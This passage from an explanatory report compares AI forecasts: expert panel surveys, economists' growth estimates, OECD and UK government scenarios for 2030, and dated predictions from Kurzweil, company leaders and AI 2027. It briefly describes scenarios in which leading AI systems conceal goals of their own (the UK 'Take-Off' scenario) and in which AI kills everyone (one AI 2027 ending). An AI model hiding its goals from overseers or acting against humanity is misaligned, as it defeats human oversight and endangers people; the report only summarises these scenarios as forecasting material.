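For work hours in 2030, the experts' pooled forecast has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Their own uncertainty accounts for 53% of the variance and disagreement among them for 47%, equivalent to standard deviations of 16 and 15 points. For the end of 2025, the equivalents are about 4.6 points for uncertainty and 3.4 for disagreement. Both grow for later dates, but disagreement grows faster. Over all questions of this kind, uncertainty accounts for 49% of the variance and disagreement for 51%.

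Forecasters' written reasons can show that they reached similar numbers through very different reasoning. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* gives an example from the November and December 2025 wave. Some panellists saw high company valuations and the rush to build data centres as a bubble. Others thought AI agents would let companies raise their revenues without hiring. A stock-market crash would give the second group much more reason than the first to change its forecasts.

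### AGI, on one condition

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about a demanding form of AGI. To qualify, a system on sale to the public must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks of each mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost up to five times as much to run as the human labour. The milestone is reached when more than half of LEAP's panellists agree that such a system exists.

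FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Panellists then gave dates on the assumption that it would. The experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of it happening before 2100, and their median date was 2047.

Newspapers could easily report 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. But the 50% applies only to futures in which the panel agrees before 2100. Multiplying by 80% gives the overall chance:

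| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

If the overall chance rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058. The condition therefore makes the date seven or eight years earlier. This calculation multiplies two group medians, so it may not match any one expert's view. The chance by 2030 must be well below the 20% for 2039, but the published quartiles aren't enough to work out how far below.

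The definition, by contrast, pushes the date later. AI could surpass the best lawyers, accountants and programmers and still not meet the definition because it was only average in one other occupation. The panel must also notice and agree that AI has met it, which could take years if people dispute what the system can do.

Even so, the definition can't explain why LEAP's date is later than AI Impacts', whose 2024 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042. HLMI should be harder to reach because it also covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. LEAP's system must be on sale and the panel must recognise it, while HLMI only has to be feasible, but these extra steps would have to take a long time to make up the difference. The two surveys probably reached people with different opinions, or their wording prompted different answers.

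### Results that came early

The panel has already underestimated progress on several benchmarks. For example, in the survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33% by the time FRI published the results, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. However, a quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

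A reader of FRI's post objected that this score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier systems had solved one each, and three different problems between them. With so few problems, the standard error of a 33% score is

√(0.33 × 0.67 ÷ 15) ≈ 12 percentage points,

so the result is weak evidence of how far GPT-5.2 was ahead. It still settles the forecast, because the question concerns the best recorded score.

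The forecast of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 referred to the first three tiers of problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the fourth and hardest tier in September. AI systems have therefore almost certainly passed the panel's forecast for the first three. Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more by 2030.

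Panellists predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of 2026, and one system came close to the median expert and superforecaster predictions before the survey closed. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which meant that more than four-fifths of the rise the median expert expected by the end of the year had occurred in under three weeks.

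The panel's longer forecast looks even more cautious. The median expert gave an even chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the public 2037. The experts expected the horizon to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, a little more than one doubling, within about eight months, but they allowed up to four years for about one more doubling, from 3.4 to eight hours. At the recent pace of roughly one doubling every four months, the horizon would be near 12 hours by the end of 2026. METR's tasks are mostly too short to measure such horizons well, so the true figure may remain uncertain.

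The Millennium Prize forecast could also be resolved sooner than expected. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) links that model to a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the seven prize problems. A company's claim doesn't resolve the question, and mathematicians would need time to check any proof.

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can also measure how their views change. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.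 The superforecasters had been much more sceptical than the experts in the 2022 tournament, but their average rating was now close to the experts'. They now expected faster progress on time horizons and AGI.

### A disputed question about three scenarios

In one of its first questions, LEAP asked panellists how far AI would have advanced by the end of 2030. The panellists read three scenarios and predicted what share of the panel would choose each one, in 2030, as the best match for what had happened. In the table, the description of the slow scenario comes from the text of the question. The other two descriptions come from FRI's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of a later study with the same three scenario names.

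| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Does about half of freelance jobs that take a person eight hours | Completes coding tasks that take a person five days | Outperforms all software engineers |
| Research | Reviews the literature but rarely solves hard problems | Runs semi-autonomous laboratories | Creates major new technologies by itself |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers slowly, with occasional help | Move around homes and do basic tasks | Do nearly all household tasks faster than people |
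| Average predicted share of LEAP's experts | 28% | 49% | 23% |

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objects that even the slow scenario includes a great deal of progress, so panellists who expected AI to stagnate had no scenario that matched their view. Calling that much progress "slow" could also lead people to expect more progress. Each scenario also combines software, science, novels, songs and robots, which may advance at very different speeds. A world with superb programs and clumsy robots fits none of the three scenarios, and two panellists who agreed on every detail of that world could choose different ones.

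Connacher Murphy, one of LEAP's designers, replied that the question asks for the best match, so people who expect less progress than the slow scenario describes should still choose it. The instructions also said that some capabilities might advance faster than others. Adding scenarios would have lengthened an already long question, and other LEAP questions cover extreme outcomes. Some panellists had even said that AI had already reached the slow scenario. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to FRI, added that most respondents did not seem to consider the slow scenario an implausible lower limit.

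The reply explains how to classify a stagnant future, but the 28% still combines stagnation with considerable progress, so readers can't tell from it how likely the experts thought stagnation was. They also can't tell whether the wording influenced the answers, because the question was asked in only one version. Bouchard rightly points to the AI Impacts surveys, where researchers found the gap between answers about "tasks" and "occupations" only because they asked about both.

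Later evidence gives less support to Bouchard's claim that the slow scenario is far too fast. In a comment on a later post, Bouchard put the chance of such capabilities by the end of 2030 at well below one in 1,000. For software, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) already gives the Mythos preview a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, twice the length of the jobs in the slow scenario. Freelance work is messier than METR's tasks, so this evidence is only suggestive. Bouchard has a stronger case on household robots, noting that the Metaculus forecast for a reliable, general one was mid-2032. But the slow scenario's robot needs help and a predictable kitchen, so it is easier to build.

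A second objection is that FRI at first misdescribed the percentages. It reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, points out that the question asked what share of panellists would vote for "rapid" in 2030. Two experts could correctly answer 23% while expecting very different futures. One might be certain that 2030 will be a borderline case in which 23% of the panel votes for "rapid". The other might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone votes for it, and otherwise expect nobody to.

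The best answer also depends on how divided the panel will be. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 10% to vote for it wrongly if it doesn't. The expected share is

0.23 × 80% + 0.77 × 10% = 26%.

FRI scored the question by squared error, so 26% would be her best answer. Few panellists probably did this calculation during the survey. The question was three and a half pages long, and one superforecaster later admitted misreading it.

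FRI corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. FRI defends the format on the grounds that a vote in 2030 can be scored, unlike a private opinion about "rapid progress". Ezra Karger, another of LEAP's designers, also argues that predicting one's peers separates a stubborn person's own view from the view of the group. titotal accepts the need for questions that can be scored but would also ask for a direct probability. Asking for both would have been better, since most readers want to know the direct probability.

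### Economic growth in each scenario

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios to separate progress in AI from its effects on the American economy. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

Economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance of being the closest match in 2030 and the rapid one 14%, leaving 39% for the slow one. Their combined 61% for moderate or rapid progress was close to the AI experts' 62%, the public's 59% and the superforecasters' 55%. The corresponding vote shares in LEAP add up to 72%, but LEAP had different respondents and reported their answers differently, so the gap isn't evidence that anyone had become more cautious.

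Despite expecting such large advances, the median respondent in each group predicted annual economic growth of only 2.5%, compared with a typical medium-run forecast of 2.0% from government agencies and private forecasters, according to the abstract of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, reads the results as showing that the slow scenario adds almost nothing to growth and the moderate one adds 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. In the rapid scenario, economists expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, describes growth in the fastest scenarios as unseen since the Second World War, but FRI says the United States last had a decade above 3.5% in 1992–2001.

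The effects on work are larger. In 2025, 62.6% of American adults had a job or were looking for one. For 2050, economists expected 59.2% after slow progress, 57.0% after moderate progress and 55.0% after rapid progress, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. Weighting these figures by the economists' probabilities gives

0.39 × 59.2% + 0.47 × 57.0% + 0.14 × 55.0% = 57.6%.

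They forecast 58% when no scenario was specified, so their answers are consistent with each other, unlike the AI Impacts dates for tasks and occupations. In the rapid scenario, economists attributed only about half of the forecast decline, or ten million jobs, to AI.

Economists were very unsure how any given scenario would affect the economy. Within the rapid scenario, their 80% interval for participation in 2050 ran from 45.5% to 61%, a range of 15.5 points, while the central forecasts for slow and rapid progress differed by 4.2 points. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a finding that 5.2% of the variance lies between scenarios. If so, knowing for certain which scenario would occur would reduce the standard deviation by less than 3% (1 − √0.948). Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable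 AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will exist.

In written responses, the economists gave several reasons for expecting modest growth from powerful AI. Some expected AI to raise productivity as slowly as electricity and personal computers did. Others expected human labour to remain a bottleneck in some industries, or thought that power plants and data centres would take too long to build. An ageing population and trade wars could also cancel out some of the gains. Among the fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts, some expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these obstacles before 2030.

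The lack of a stagnation scenario matters less for these growth forecasts than for LEAP's vote shares, because the economists expected hardly any extra growth even from slow progress. A sudden halt in AI progress could still hurt the economy by reducing investment. Murphy and colleagues cite economist Jason Furman's estimate that the AI boom accounted for roughly half of American growth in the first half of 2025.

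## OECD and UK government scenarios for 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute attached percentages to its slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. Two sets of scenarios written for governments in 2026 are similarly detailed but have no percentages. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four scenarios for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five, mainly for British officials. Both teams consulted experts mostly to decide which futures to describe, and neither published any expert's predicted dates.

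### What the OECD asked its experts

Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the literature, extrapolated some trends and interviewed nine researchers, including the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro. Eight of the nine worked at universities and one at the UK's AI Security Institute, so none worked for a company that builds the leading AI systems. A larger OECD expert group then reviewed the drafts.

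The interviewers asked what the best systems would reliably do by 2030, what they would still fail to do, and what evidence pointed either way. They also asked when, if ever, AI would exceed human performance on most capabilities with little or no human input. The paper gives no specific years for this. Some experts expected fairly slow progress until 2030 but systems as capable as people in later decades, while others doubted that AI would match people even on that timescale. The experts also had little confidence in predicting when specific capabilities would arrive. The paper doesn't list individual answers, so readers can't recount them as they can the votes of Skouson's panel.

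The four scenarios differ in how fast the most advanced systems improve:

- **Progress stalls:** systems in 2030 closely resemble those of 2025, though more people use them.
- **Progress slows:** they handle well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days, with people checking important decisions.
- **Progress continues:** they complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer.
- **Progress accelerates:** they match or surpass people at most or all cognitive work.

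The experts expected progress to fall within the two middle scenarios. Some also thought acceleration was plausible, and some thought a stall was. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence can't rule out any of the four scenarios.

Calling all four scenarios plausible does not mean they are equally likely. The word could describe chances of 25% each, or of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The chances need not add up to 100%, because the four scenarios don't cover every possible future.

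### The vision scale

Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each of nine scales, which cover abilities from language to robotics. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The scales range from problems that AI has already solved (level 1) to reproducing every aspect of the human ability (level 5). The middle levels often have benchmarks, but the higher ones frequently lack tests, so experts estimated AI's performance at those levels.

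The OECD places AI at a level only if its performance there is robust and reliable, which is a much stricter test than a good benchmark score. Software passed an estimate of human accuracy on ImageNet in 2015, but the OECD's ratings from November 2024 put computer vision at level 3.

The vision scale has four dimensions: how varied the objects are, how varied the surroundings are, how the system learns, and how many kinds of task it can do. Hobbs and colleagues give the vision level for each scenario but do not describe what each level requires. The table below applies the OECD's general rules to an invented hospital camera system. Its examples are an interpretation, not the OECD's own definitions.

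| Level | What the hospital system might do | Where the OECD uses this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read barcodes on wristbands in steady light | – |
| 2 | Notice a person on the floor of one ward, from one fixed camera | – |
| 3 | Detect falls in several wards and lighting conditions, if they resemble those in its training data | Late 2024; progress stalls; progress slows |
| 4 | Work in unfamiliar, crowded wards and learn new tasks from a few examples | Progress continues |
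| 5 | See whatever an attentive nurse would see, in any conditions | Progress accelerates |

In the paper's "Digital-Only AI" variant, vision stays at level 3 while progress continues in other areas, because systems improve only slowly at interpreting complex real-world surroundings. This suggests that level 4 requires interpreting such surroundings better than level 3 does.

Vision scores 3 in 2030 whether progress stalls or slows, because in the slow scenario it improves only a little, by less than one level. Language stays at 3 if progress stalls but reaches 4 if it slows, so the language score would distinguish the two scenarios.

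### Why robots score lower

Physical manipulation and robotic intelligence both start at level 2, one below vision. They stay there if progress stalls or slows, and reach level 3 if it continues but only level 4 if it accelerates. Manipulation means handling objects, which requires touch and constant adjustment as well as sight. Robotic intelligence means acting independently in a natural environment, including dealing with people, uncertainty and ethical questions.

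Better vision has helped robots interpret their surroundings, but Hobbs and colleagues list other obstacles: robots have too little good training data, and they perform poorly in new places and on long sequences of actions. In a variant of the slow scenario called "Simple Robots", both robotics scores rise to 3 while vision stays at 3. So in the OECD's view, robots could improve noticeably with today's level of vision.

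### How to test the vision forecast in 2030

If progress continues, vision should be at level 4 in 2030. The OECD sets no pass mark for this in the scenarios, but its four dimensions suggest what to look for:

| Dimension | Evidence for level 4 | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Systems recognise rare, damaged or half-hidden objects almost as well as common ones | Accuracy still drops sharply on such objects |
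| Surroundings | Results at unfamiliar sites and in bad weather are close to those in familiar conditions | Each new site needs its own training data |
| Learning | Systems learn a new object from a few pictures and still recognise it months later | Developers have to retrain the system for each new object |
| Tasks | One system can detect, track and measure things and explain what is happening | Most tasks still need a separate system |

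The tests would have to come from independent organisations and use unpublished images, because developers could otherwise train on the test images. A higher ImageNet score would be almost worthless as evidence, because ImageNet tests only one kind of task.

The simplest test of the forecast is the OECD's own rating in 2030. A rating of 3 or 5 would refute the forecast. But the scales are still a trial version that the OECD intends to revise, so a score could change because a level had been redefined. A fair test would use the original definitions.

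Even a level 4 rating for vision would not confirm the whole scenario, because vision also reaches level 4 in another variant, "Forgetful AI", where systems remain poor at learning and remembering after their release.

### The numbers behind the scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues also used data from METR to estimate the length of tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate by mid-2030. If progress stalls, this length doubles once more and then stops growing. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. If progress continues, the doubling time stays constant, and if it accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

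| Type of task | Starting length | Doubling time | Stalls | Slows | Continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 137 minutes | 7 months | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days |
| Mathematics | 119 minutes | 2.9 months | 3 hours | 17 days | Over a month |
| Computer use | 1.8 minutes | 4 months | 3 minutes | 3 hours | Over a month |
| Simulated robot arm | 1.8 minutes | 6 months | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days |
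| Driving | 93 minutes | 20 months | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day |

Performance on robot arm tasks has improved about as fast as performance on software engineering, but only in simulation. Driving, the only real-world physical task, has the longest doubling time by far.

The 24 days for software engineering are easy to misread. About eight doublings fit in before mid-2030, which gives

137 minutes × 2⁸ ≈ 35,000 minutes.

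That is 24 days of work around the clock, or more than 14 weeks for a person working 40 hours a week. The scenario's text describes tasks that take a person "roughly a month", so the text and the numbers imply quite different systems.

The accelerating scenario assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, a figure that Hobbs and colleagues call relatively arbitrary. With 30% the scenario would arrive in 2027, with 3% in 2034, and with no acceleration in 2037. These dates come from assumptions about a trend line, not from the experts' answers.

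### Has progress already ruled out a stall?

In software engineering, AI has already passed the stalled scenario's limit of about four hours. The Government Office for Science reports a METR result of 12 hours for February 2026, the month the OECD published its paper. METR later measured at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos preview.

AI systems have also moved well past the "some university level mathematics" that the scenario describes. Hobbs and colleagues reported a best score of 20% on FrontierMath in 2025, and GPT-6 Astra has since solved nearly all of the benchmark's hardest tier.

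These results don't rule out every version of a stall. One variant, "AI as a Narrow Tool", allows systems to become much better at coding and mathematics while their other abilities hardly change. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that progress could also stop in 2027, at a higher level than the scenario assumes.

Progress in computer vision could still stall. The ImageNet record appears not to have been broken since 2022, and recent gains in face search are limited to one narrow task. Neither result shows that systems can now reliably interpret unfamiliar, cluttered scenes. Robotics could stall too, since there is still no clear public evidence that a robot can fold laundry as well as shop staff.

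### Five British scenarios

The Government Office for Science produced its first set of scenarios in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. The team chose five "critical uncertainties", factors that were important and hard to predict: the capability, safety and adoption of AI, access to it, and geopolitics. With two extreme outcomes for each, there were 32 combinations. The team removed the incoherent ones, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, so the selection does not show which futures they thought likely.

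For the 2026 edition, the team kept this framework and rewrote the evidence and the scenarios, using a literature review, workshops and peer review. It scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5. Two of the scores show how the scenarios differ:

| Scenario | Capability | Labour displacement | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | Limited adoption adds little to economic growth |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | Powerful models that anyone can download spread widely, as does misuse |
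| Augmented Growth | 3 | 2 | The economy booms, and people stay involved in most tasks |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | AI replaces many office workers, and much of the profit goes abroad |
| Take-Off | 5 | 5 | AI outperforms experts, but the leading systems conceal goals of their own |

An annex groups the scenarios into three capability trajectories. In the first, AI outperforms experts where answers are easy to check, as in programming, but struggles with open-ended work. Robots do repetitive jobs in controlled places such as factories. In the second, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks, and robots do some work in changing surroundings, though rarely outside industry. In the third, AI beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and robots handle complex work in many industries. None of the trajectories has a separate score for vision.

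Even the lowest capability score in the UK scenarios means systems "substantially more capable" than those of 2026, so none of them matches the OECD scenario in which progress stalls. The Government Office for Science says its scenarios are not predictions, but its first key finding predicts without qualification that AI capabilities "will continue to increase".

Agreement between the two exercises is weak evidence that either is right, because some of the British text closely follows the OECD's, including a nearly identical sentence about what robots can do in the fastest scenario. The OECD paper's lead drafter, Hamish Hobbs, also shares a name with one of the British reviewers, who is presumably the same person.

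### What changed since the first edition

The first edition came out in April 2025, although some headings in the new report date it to 2024. The Government Office for Science replaced it because AI's abilities, investment in AI, its adoption and geopolitics had all changed so much. For example, METR's 50% time horizon had grown 180-fold, from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, or roughly one doubling every three months. Elsewhere the report gives a doubling time of about seven months, which would have produced a horizon of about 40 minutes. The OECD's "continues" scenario also assumes a seven-month doubling time for software, which would be a slowdown from this recent pace.

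The team renamed "AI Disappoints" to "Slow Burn" because it now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. Even without better models, companies could find new uses for existing ones. "AI Wild West" became "Open Frontier", and the team cut its capability score from 3 to 1 to represent slower progress. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" became "Transformation Economy", and the team raised its adoption score from 3 to 5 because AI could displace so many workers only if most firms used it.

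The new scenario "Augmented Growth" adds a more hopeful future in which AI is powerful but fairly safe. It replaced "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which the team merged into "Take-Off". After peer review, the team also made labour displacement a sixth uncertainty, because how widely firms use AI and how many jobs it replaces are separate questions.

### Are scenarios a good way to use experts?

The main argument for scenarios is that governments have to prepare for more than the most likely outcome. Officials can test a policy against all five British scenarios, see where it fails and look for measures that help in several of them, which they can't do with a single median date. Scenarios also show how developments might interact. For example, equally capable AI could raise wages in one scenario and unemployment in another.

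The Government Office for Science goes further, arguing that calculating probabilities can't resolve this kind of uncertainty. That is true, but officials still need probabilities to decide how much to spend. Suppose a retraining programme costs £1 billion and would save £5 billion if AI displaced many workers by 2030, but nothing otherwise. The programme is worth funding if the chance of mass displacement is above 20% (£1 billion ÷ £5 billion). Officials could get the idea for the programme from a scenario, but they couldn't use the scenario to tell whether that chance is 5% or 50%.

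When scenarios come without probabilities, officials may assume their own without saying so. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the UK government scenarios, it treated highly capable AI as a baseline assumption and used only the three scenarios with medium or high capability. It did this to test its plans under pressure, but its exercise left out a future in which progress slows, which the full set was meant to cover.

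Scenarios are also very hard to score. The OECD considers levels 3, 4 and 5 all plausible for vision in 2030, so none of those outcomes would prove it wrong. The British scenarios are even harder to score, because they can overlap and they assume that the UK government does nothing new in response to AI. If mass unemployment doesn't happen, the scenario may have been wrong, or a new policy may have prevented it. *AI 2027*, a privately written scenario, is easier to check because it gives dates.

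A scenario's individual claims can still be tested if they are precise enough, like the four-hour limit for software. The OECD could make its next scenarios much easier to score by publishing a pass mark for each level and asking each interviewee for the probability that AI will reach it by 2030.

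## Optimistic published predictions: Kurzweil, company leaders and AI 2027

Inventors, company leaders and small research groups often date their predictions, while the OECD and the British government mostly avoided doing so. The dates they give are usually much earlier than those from surveys. Some of these dates have passed, and others depend on trend lines that anyone can recalculate.

### Kurzweil's forecast for 2029

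In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that computers would match human performance by 2029 and far exceed it by the 2040s. His main evidence was the exponential growth of computing power. He projected this growth forward to the point where a computer could do as many calculations as he thought a human brain did. He also cited rapid progress in speech recognition and brain modelling.

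Exponential growth limits how much some errors change this kind of forecast. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows about 65,000-fold between 2005 and 2029. If the brain needs ten times as much as expected, the date moves by only five years. But estimates of the brain's capacity vary by several factors of ten, and a thousandfold underestimate would delay the date by 15 years. Also, no one has shown that a computer with a brain's processing power would have its abilities. Sarma and colleagues make both points about a more elaborate model of this type, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. Her median date was about 2050, but analysts who put recent data into such models get dates around 2030, close to Kurzweil's.

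Skouson compared Kurzweil's forecast with his own panel's. The trends he cites from the book don't measure vision, so he argued by analogy that vision depends heavily on processing power and that image software resembles speech software. He found almost no standard tests that could supply a trend for vision, apart from NIST's face recognition results, which he extended to 2030 himself. Image sensors had a ten-year record of exponential improvement, but Morgan Mackey, who had described that trend in a paper for Air University, expected it to level off once consumers stopped wanting better cameras.

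Skouson concluded that Kurzweil and the panel both expected significant advances by 2030, but that most panellists did not expect all of computer vision to mature by then. Human-like performance would presumably include visual understanding for humanoid robots and visual thinking systems, the two items that no majority of the panel expected by 2030. On most other items, the panel was about as optimistic as Kurzweil.

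Skouson also checked two of Kurzweil's claims about what machines had already done. Kurzweil wrote that they could recognise faces in 1999, but laboratory systems were only about 80% effective in 2002. He also wrote that robots had driven nearly across the United States in normal traffic "with no human intervention". In 1995, a vehicle from Carnegie Mellon University made a trip of about 3,000 miles, but people worked the throttle and brakes, and the computer never drove for more than 70 miles at a time. Skouson calls the claim technically correct, but working the throttle and brakes is human intervention. Overstating what machines can already do can lead forecasters to predict later advances too early.

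Skouson cites two sources for disagreement with Kurzweil but doesn't describe their arguments. One is a 2006 discussion of Kurzweil's book. The other is a magazine article from 2002, three years before the book came out, so it can't have been a response to it.

In 2020 the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to judge 105 statements about 2019 that Kurzweil had published in 1999, and they rated more than half false. An earlier assessment of his predictions for 2009 was split roughly evenly between true and false. Kurzweil's 2029 forecast is still open. The easiest version to check is his $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by conversation.

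### Five statements from AI companies

Kurzweil predicted 24 years ahead, but heads of AI companies often predict only one or two years ahead. They have seen unreleased systems, which should help them predict, but they also need to attract investors. Sarma and colleagues warn that a company's forecasts and its spending reinforce each other, so the two aren't independent evidence.

The statements below appear in *2025 in AI predictions*, which reviews dated forecasts and judges those due by the end of 2025. The last three outcomes are editorial judgements.

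| Source | Made in | Wording | Deadline | Outcome by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." | End of 2025 | Mostly false |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | "In 3 to 6 months… AI is writing 90 percent of the code." | September 2025 | False for code in general |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 2025 | "most of the code that's going toward these efforts is written by AI" | 12 to 18 months later | No independent count |
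| OpenAI | 2025 | "In 2026, we expect AI to be capable of making very small discoveries." | End of 2026 | Reached early in mathematics |
| Anthropic | 2025 | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Not yet due |

In 2025 Musk predicted that a digital superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", would arrive that year or, failing that, in 2026 "for sure". Four weeks of 2026 remain, and the prediction is hard to judge because AI already surpasses people at some tasks but fails at others that people find easy. "Anything" is a very demanding criterion, and thezvi's newsletter *AI #196*, from late November 2026, still calls AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing.

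Amodei said in October 2025 that his prediction about AI-written code had come true within Anthropic and at some of its customers. The review calls it false "in the relevant sense" and rejects the number of lines as a measure. Both verdicts are defensible because Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant or how to measure AI's share of it. Zuckerberg at least specified his own company's work, but outsiders would have to rely on Meta for the count.

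OpenAI's forecast was too cautious. The company expected more significant discoveries only in 2028 and beyond, but AI had solved hundreds of important open mathematical problems by October 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

Anthropic's definition of "powerful AI" is more detailed than most. The system must be able to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, operate any digital interface an office worker uses, reason through tasks lasting days or weeks, and interact with the physical world. Sarma and colleagues report that in January 2026 Amodei predicted Nobel-level performance in multiple fields within one to two years. The later end of that range is January 2028, about a year after Anthropic's original deadline.

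Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, set a different test for AGI: a system should be able to invent a conjecture as deep as the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers. In 2025 he thought this was probably three to five years away. thezvi reports that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge have since proved the hypothesis. Even if the proof is correct, it would not meet Hassabis's test, because Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859.

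The review assesses 12 predictions about 2025 from company leaders, researchers and commentators. Nine overestimated AI progress, one underestimated it, one was partly right, and one, from the prominent sceptic Gary Marcus, was fully correct. As the review acknowledges, people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to publish short-term predictions, so these results don't show that forecasters in general were too optimistic.

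Its true-or-false verdicts can also be unfair. One prediction marked "false" gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. That left a 40% chance that none would, and the forecast's Brier score of 0.36 is only moderately bad.

### AI 2027 and its pace

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI companies might automate their own research. AI systems first take over programming and then the rest of AI research. Each generation helps build the next one faster. By the end of 2027 the best systems far surpass people, and in one of the two endings they later kill everyone.

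The first big step in AI 2027 is a "superhuman coder", which can do any programming task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. It arrives in March 2027 in the scenario, but AI 2027's rough median forecast at the time was 2028. Todd explains that the scenario follows the mode, the single most likely date, which can be earlier than the median.

In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the group estimates that events have moved roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. The superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication in the story, so at that pace it would take

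23 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 35 months,

and arrive in March 2028. By October, Todd was citing a later estimate from the group of 70–90%, which would bring the date forward to somewhere between mid-2027 and January 2028.

A single percentage combines measures that have moved at different speeds. In the scenario, the largest AI company has annual revenue of $38 billion by September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's actual annual revenue at around $65 billion, so revenue has grown faster than in the scenario even though the overall pace has been slower.

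The group now forecasts a slightly different milestone, the "automated coder", which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also brought forward by about a year and a half their dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

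### How a time horizon becomes a date

These forecasts rely heavily on METR's time horizons. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, and it has doubled faster since 2024. Kokotajlo now puts the doubling time at four months and Lifland at four and a half. Both previously put it at five and a half.

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster also needs to decide how long a horizon the milestone requires. Kokotajlo's requirement for the automated coder is an 80% horizon of one year of a skilled person's work. The wait is then

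doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon).

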